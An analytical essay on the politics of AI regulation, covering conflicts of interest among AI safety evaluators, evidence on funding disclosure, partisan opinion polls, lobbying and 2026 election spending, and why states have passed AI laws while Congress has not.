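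*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing. It finds that many of these organisations share donors and that the same people move between them and industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in the forum's written standard for independence misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

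A job offer may be the most tempting of these. An evaluator on a non-profit salary could be hoping for a job at Anthropic that pays several times as much, and neither METR's refusal of company money nor a list of its donors would reveal that. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they have assessed would help, though it would also make them harder to recruit.

The conflict is much plainer at Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as an evaluator on 18 September, because Anthropic says it will fund Accenture's work directly. The fee is unconfirmed. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least that much in the effort.

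Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products. Anthropic had announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and a dedicated business group would help clients adopt it, so a damaging evaluation could hurt Accenture's own sales. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers, including Hinton, published a letter saying that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies, a condition Accenture does not meet. Accenture's role also appears to conflict with the criteria Anthropic published in October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, evaluators must own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

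ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers. More customers would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but all of them would be AI companies. The critics who searched METR's donors for a hidden link to Anthropic gave less attention to Accenture, which Anthropic pays openly.

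### Money on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation have at least as many financial ties, and theirs are often more direct. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that fought California's SB 1047, takes money from large technology companies and says these companies have no vote on its positions. Tarbell gives much the same assurance about its donors, and anyone who accepts only one of these assurances should have a reason. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose data policy centre criticised both the pause letter and SB 1047, has listed Google, Meta and Microsoft among its supporters.

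Sacks has faced questions about his own investments. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* reports that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold most of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings. But in July 2025 Craft led a $22 million investment in Vultron, which makes AI tools for government contractors, and Vultron's announcement mentioned Sacks's White House role. The New York Times later counted 449 remaining holdings with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest.

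Investors also own or run some of the media that criticise the safety movement. Sacks co-hosts the *All-In* podcast with other investors. Mike Solana, who founded Pirate Wires, was an executive for years at Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. That tie does not make the Pirate Wires report on Coxon's publicist wrong, and it is unclear which way it would bias the publication, because Founders Fund has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

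During the fight over SB 1047 in 2024, each side used a scientist's financial interests to question his or her credibility. Opponents pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. He gave up his shares and challenged the bill's opponents to do the same. Supporters pointed out that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who wrote an article against the bill, was leading World Labs, a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Both scientists may have been sincere, but only Hendrycks gave up the financial interest that raised doubts about his motives.

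Companies also support academic research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those with traceable funding had received money from large technology companies. Support can also take other forms. Anthropic gives economists at the University of Chicago access to Claude and training in its use. For its *Enabling independent research*, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR study its usage data. Only Anthropic could supply those data, which makes the research valuable but also gives researchers a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

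### What disclosure does to trust

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding biases research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with studies that had other sponsors. The companies' studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Some suspicion is therefore reasonable, but bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may test the drugs they think most likely to work.

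In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers varied how well designed each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (a government agency) or no funder. Compared with government funding, company funding roughly halved the odds that a doctor would report being more willing to prescribe the drug. Doctors marked down well-designed trials for company funding about as much as poorly designed ones.

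The doctors were right to consider who funded a study, but they should have discounted its results less when the design was rigorous, because a rigorous design leaves less room for bias. Critics of METR make a similar mistake when they dismiss a published test because of METR's donors.

People can also discount a biased adviser's advice too little. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Having to disclose this made their advice worse. Their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected to be discounted. Participants did discount the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates rose from about $17 to about $18.

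Nobody would check the advisers' individual suggestions, and it is similarly hard to check what a former employee tells a senator in private about an AI company. Disclosing a conflict of interest first will not necessarily make the employee's account more accurate.

Rules that limit a funder's influence may also do little for public trust. Besley, Zahry and colleagues tested several such rules for research with an industry partner and found that they hardly made the research seem fairer (*Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, 2019). The rules can still be worth having if they improve the research, and officials who read the funding contract may appreciate them even if the public does not.

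### Which ties matter, and what has been tried

A tie is a real reason for doubt when someone who gains from a finding can reward or punish the person who reports it. By this standard, Accenture's direct funding and its business selling Claude are the most serious ties in the dispute. Next are METR's need for continued access and the chance that its staff will want jobs at the companies they assess. Karnofsky's marriage was a serious conflict while he helped run Open Philanthropy, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt METR, which he does not run. A past grant from Bankman-Fried or a belief in effective altruism does not by itself identify anyone who could change a finding today.

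Anthropic's flotation could create stronger ties between the company and safety groups than any its critics have found. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to safety groups, those groups will depend directly on the founders. METR's ban on employees' donations offers some protection, but groups without such a rule would have to decide whether to refuse the money.

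Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and many organisations already practise it. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists paid work that the research group did for xAI and Anthropic, among others. The timing of disclosure also matters. Epoch published its FrontierMath test before revealing, in December 2024, that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems. Some mathematicians who had written problems did not know this, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them.

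When funders pool their money, no single company pays for a given finding. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund with several philanthropists to pay for outside safety research, starting with about $10 million. The Health Effects Institute has studied air pollution since 1980 with roughly equal funding from the American government and carmakers. When industry challenged a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths, the institute reanalysed the data and confirmed the result in 2000. But pooling is not enough if the industry keeps control of the research. American tobacco companies jointly funded research from 1954, and their lawyers helped to choose projects that would cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

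METR also receives public money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. Government funding frees an evaluator from depending on AI companies but gives politicians influence over it. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American AI Safety Institute's name and gave the institute a mission closer to the administration's priorities.

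The best test of changing who pays comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay their own private auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system, while in the other the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

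The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Anthropic says evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would copy one part of the Gujarat system. Amodei's November proposal would also let governments license private evaluators. Unless a law adds random assignment or something similar, a company could still choose the licensed evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

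## Party politics and what lawmakers do with the advice

Assigning evaluators at random would require a law, and most voters know too little about AI to judge such a law in detail. They often rely on the known position of a party, leader or group, which is called a cue. Following a cue saves effort and works reasonably well when the leader shares the voter's values and understands the issue.

### How party leaders change opinion

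In *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) asked American students to judge a welfare plan that was either generous or strict. When the plan had no party label, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told the students which party supported the plan, they mostly followed their own party, even when its plan went against their usual views. They also denied that the label had influenced them.

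Trump's name can have a similar effect. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans became more favourable to the policy in both cases, especially those who knew little about politics. A more recent experiment by POLITICO and the polling firm Public First (not the political group of the same name) measured the effect of his endorsement in dollars. According to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, while his opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist one.

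The money was hypothetical, and none of these experiments concerned AI. Simple experiments also tend to exaggerate the effect of cues, because real news mixes a leader's position with arguments and details. Studies that use real news articles have mostly found modest effects.

A cue should also be weaker when leaders of the same party disagree. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely divide along party lines when the parties' leaders do, because they hear their own side's position most clearly. On AI, attentive Republicans hear more than one position from their own side. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* reported that Trump called the warnings a "SICK conspiracy" in September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. But Senator Josh Hawley wants companies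 to be liable for harm, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposes Trump's efforts to override state AI laws.

### Whether AI is becoming partisan

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) traces how that difference disappeared. Later surveys suggest that Democrats are now more worried. They include Fox News' *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains*, a poll reported by Axios (2026), a YouGov poll (2026) and the AP-NORC poll, whose party figures appear in Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026).

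| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Fox News, June 2025 | Confident that the government can regulate AI properly | 30% | 52% |
| Axios, May 2026 | Opinion of AI became more positive in the past year | 35% | 44% |
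| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC (Pointer), September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

Trump attacked the warnings between the two surveys in the last two rows. The gap between the parties grew from 5 points in early summer to 22 in late September, with most of the change among Republicans. If each poll interviewed about 400 people from each party, the margin of error for that 17-point increase would be about nine points, so the increase probably wasn't due to chance.

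But different organisations conducted the two polls, using different panels and slightly different questions. Even if the gap did grow, Trump's posts may not have caused it. Democrats may have grown more worried because they dislike the technology billionaires who support him, and some Republicans may have disliked hearing the companies' leaders ask for regulation. To separate these explanations, a pollster would need to survey the same people before and after a statement by Trump.

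Trump had not persuaded most Republicans that AI was moving at the right speed, since 54% still said it was developing too fast. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, as saying that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

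The Fox News row shows a different kind of partisanship. Trump had been president for five months when Republicans said they trusted the government to regulate AI. Questions about "the government" partly measure what people think of whoever runs it, so these answers could reverse under a Democratic president even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

The parties could still move further apart. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects followed existing political divisions. However, politicians may have little to gain from exploiting these divisions, because campaigning on AI could win them agreement without gaining them activists. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed competing political arguments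 about AI and jobs to 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The arguments changed participants' policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take political action and less supportive of the most extreme petitions.

### Trust in the parties and in Trump

Neither party has an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Los Angeles Times adds that only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on the issue, and roughly three in ten chose neither. In March, NBC News' *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* reported a similar split, with Republicans at 20% and Democrats at 19%.

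Sixty-seven percent of adults disapprove of how Trump handles AI. In an earlier survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. Answers were less polarised on AI regulation than on the others, as one would expect if many people had not yet connected the issue with their party.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters wanted careful development. However, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. With no option favoured by even a third of voters, a legislator who favours caution cannot easily tell which kind of law voters would support.

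### Sanders and Bannon

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute hosted the event, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* and Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, although Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces* (2026) describes the two men as its organisers. Sanders's spokesperson said Sanders and Bannon were not coordinating. Other speakers included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

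An alliance like this lets voters on both sides hear the warning from someone they already like. A Republican who would ignore Sanders may listen to Bannon, who has spent about a year warning his podcast audience about AI. Their alliance is also some evidence that the worry does not come from one party's general outlook, since the two men agree on little else.

Sanders and Bannon agree much less about what to do, and their proposals share almost nothing that a senator could put in a bill. Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence and wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with China. Bannon said the answer was executive action, not legislation, and wants to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital markets.

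Both also distrust the executives who now agree with them. Bannon accused AI companies of using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". David Sacks makes much the same charge against Anthropic, but he concludes that Washington should regulate less, whereas Bannon thinks it should act without the companies' help.

No poll from these months appears to have tested how voters respond to Sanders or Bannon speaking about AI, so the effect of their alliance on voters is unknown. The alliance has had limited success in Congress. The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* argues that blurred party lines have slowed legislation. This is plausible because party leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and they have a reason to wait when an issue divides their own members.

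### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV is more popular with American voters than either party and may be the best-liked public figure who warns about AI. In April 2026, Puck (2026) found that 58% of voters viewed him favourably and 16% unfavourably. The Democratic and Republican parties were each viewed favourably by 42% and unfavourably by more than half.

The Pope's first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, was about AI. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah attended its presentation at the Vatican on 25 May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026). A week later, the Pope's net favourability was +37 points and Trump's was −17, OSV News reported. The encyclical evidently did not ruin the Pope's standing, but these ratings are not evidence that he changed anyone's opinion of AI.

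Two surveys measured agreement with the Pope's statements about AI without naming him as the source. YouGov found that 83% of Americans agreed with a statement from his encyclical that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. People who disliked the Pope agreed with his statements about as often as people who liked him. By comparison, 22% agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

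Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, presented quotations from five public figures without naming them. The Pope's call for AI developers to use moral discernment received 60% agreement, ahead of statements by Hawley (44%), Sam Altman (38%), Sacks (35%) and the investor Marc Andreessen (32%).

These surveys compare statements rather than the people who made them. The Pope may have done well because few people would dispute his statement, while Hawley and Andreessen made much more controversial claims. Since people agreed with the Pope without knowing who was speaking, his name may add little among ordinary voters. It could still matter to Catholic legislators, or to conservatives who want a reason to support regulation that does not come from Democrats or technology companies.

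### Whose advice lawmakers use

The most detailed evidence on whom legislators listen to comes from the states. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI in December 2021, and 129 offices replied. The researchers asked them to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each on AI policy.

Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to academics in general, but the difference disappeared on specific questions. On average, both parties ranked academics second on AI's ethical and social effects and third on security and economic competition.

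The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, and fewer than 2% of those invited answered. Legislators may also overstate their respect for professors because it sounds better than saying they listen to lobbyists. The survey is therefore better evidence of differences between the parties than of how much influence anyone has.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied actual bills. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for large changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it. More Republicans voted for this bill than for the first. The academics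 may have helped, but the second bill also faced less industry opposition and was less directly about racial discrimination.

In 2019, Idaho legislators unanimously passed a law that opened to public inspection the software used to assess defendants before trial. The American Bail Coalition strongly supported the law, and its industry stood to lose business if courts replaced bail with such software. The bill at first required proof that the software was free of bias, which divided legislators. Its sponsor won them over by dropping that requirement and focusing on transparency. A group with a financial interest can evidently help pass a law when legislators can judge the rule for themselves.

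The parties already differed over regulation in these years. Among the state legislators, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal government rules to looser oversight. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican local officials were also less supportive of regulating AI than Democratic ones in 2022 and 2023. Much of the present gap may therefore reflect long-standing attitudes to government more than anything Trump has said about AI.

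Less is known about whom members of Congress believe. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staff often misjudged what their constituents wanted. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors. If the same happens with AI, a member who hears mostly from companies could underestimate how many voters want rules.

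Members of Congress hear from companies more often than from anyone else. Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied Washington on AI in 2023, and about 85% of them worked for companies or corporate trade groups. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. These totals include any company with an interest in an AI provision, such as a bank or hospital chain, so they are a better measure of access than of opposition to regulation.

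Scientists have also had access to politicians. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified alongside Dario Amodei before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025. Appearing with a politician brings a scientist a larger audience, but it can also lead people to judge the warning along party lines.

In September 2023, more than 60 senators attended a private forum with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with union and civil rights leaders. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI. All of them raised their hands, but the question was so general that agreeing didn't commit them to any particular policy. The plan that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 called for spending at least $32 billion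 a year on AI innovation, but left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Trump called the warnings a conspiracy, he signed an accord on AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

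Trump had objected in earlier posts to outside limits on the industry, and the accord is fairly easy to reconcile with that position because it leaves the companies in charge of their own conduct. It also let him respond to public worry without asking Congress for a law.

Signing was weak evidence of a company's sincerity, because an executive who wants to tell senators that a law is unnecessary also has reason to sign. Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagree about whether AI needs much regulation, yet both their companies took part.

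Several of the same companies made earlier voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and their record gives some idea of what to expect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would have scored badly, so some may have behaved better than their scores suggest. A large part of the problem with voluntary promises is that outsiders could not tell whether they had.

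### Election spending

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants to replace varying state laws with light federal regulation. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, the network had $125 million from donors such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter oversight. Its main group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

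Anthropic's gift of roughly $40 million makes it harder to argue that the company calls for regulation only in speeches. The gift does not show why Anthropic wants regulation, since a company seeking regulatory capture would also support friendly candidates. It was also small compared with the $81.3 billion the company raised when it went public.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
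| Spent on the elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. For example, a group that supported 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance would expect 42 winners even if its support changed no votes.

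The contest over Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, was a better test because the two networks opposed each other directly. He lost his Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. But Leading the Future's victory hurt its funding. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, later said he would not give again.

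By autumn the industry's money had become a liability in some races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost despite a late burst of industry support. Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, according to UA.News, while NDTV Profit reports a total of $4.1 million.

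Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned against data centers and won. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe the Democratic victory as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors. But voters were also unhappy about inflation and the war in Iran, and Democrats won across the country, including in races where AI was hardly an issue. The results are good evidence that opposing the industry did not hurt these candidates, but not that it elected them.

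Supporting a candidate does not guarantee the candidate's vote either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Donors may get access instead. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the attendees were donors.

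Access of this kind may affect the details of a bill more than whether a legislator supports regulation. Leading the Future also supported Jay Obernolte, co-author of the FRONTIER Act. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* quotes the group's praise for "proven legislative champions". Obernolte's bill would regulate frontier developers but also override state laws on frontier AI, one of the network's main aims.

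The new Congress will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws and had Public First's support. They will know more about the subject than most of their colleagues, who may rely on them for advice.

### How pacing looks from China

American opponents of a slowdown often say that China would not join one. Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust the proposal. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to create barriers. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

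These complaints were mainly about American limits on chip exports, and both statements came before Amodei's essays. But Beijing has grounds to repeat them, because Amodei supports the chip limits and his plan leaves talks with authoritarian governments until last. A Chinese official who already thinks the United States wants to hold China back would discount his warning for the same reason Sacks does.

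Some people in China take the danger seriously despite suspicion of American motives. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, has joined Hinton and Bengio in warning about extreme risks from AI. He is more credible in Beijing than any American executive because he has no obvious interest in preserving an American lead.

Bannon wants to "quarantine" Chinese AI, which would confirm Beijing's suspicions, while Sanders wants a treaty that would hold both countries to the same limits. Equal limits would still favour whichever country was ahead when they began, so China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

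### Why states have passed laws and Congress has not

Large majorities often fail to get federal laws they want. In April 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks won only 54 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 most bills need to end debate. Bills must also pass the House, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

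A bill on frontier AI therefore needs Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Democrats' victories in November do not remove either obstacle. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told NDTV Profit that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes". His group could prevent a law without persuading the public or even most senators.

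In California, New York and Illinois, Democrats held the governor's office and both chambers, so they could pass AI laws without Republican support. A governor could still veto a bill, as Gavin Newsom did with California's SB 1047. Republican-led states have found it harder to act against Trump's wishes. Governor Ron DeSantis's AI "bill of rights" failed in Florida, and the White House told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill.

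The same obstacles have protected state laws from the industry. In 2025 Republicans tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. States with such rules would have lost access to $500 million in federal funds, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt also failed, and Trump then signed an executive order asking his advisers to propose a national framework with minimal burdens on companies.

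Republicans from conservative states have a particular reason to hesitate over preemption (overriding state laws). Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and told each one that a Democratic or Republican candidate held a certain position on AI, choosing the party and position at random. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost support even among his voters. In other states, they did not clearly lose support among those voters.

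The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, campaigns against preemption. People are also not good at predicting how they will vote. The survey did not tell respondents that Trump supports preemption, and knowing this might have reassured some of his voters. But respondents were randomly assigned to the candidates they saw, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

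Congress can pass a law on AI when the president wants one and few powerful groups object. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Melania Trump campaigned for it, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it. The victims were easy to identify, and lawmakers did not have to decide how fast companies may develop AI or whether states may set their own rules.

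A law on frontier models has to settle both questions, and people who support "regulation" disagree about them. Safety advocates oppose replacing California's law with a weaker federal one, while companies oppose a federal law that would add to the state rules. Each side can find enough senators to block the other's preferred bill. As more states pass laws, the industry has more to gain from a single national standard, and senators who want strict rules can ask for more in return for supporting one.
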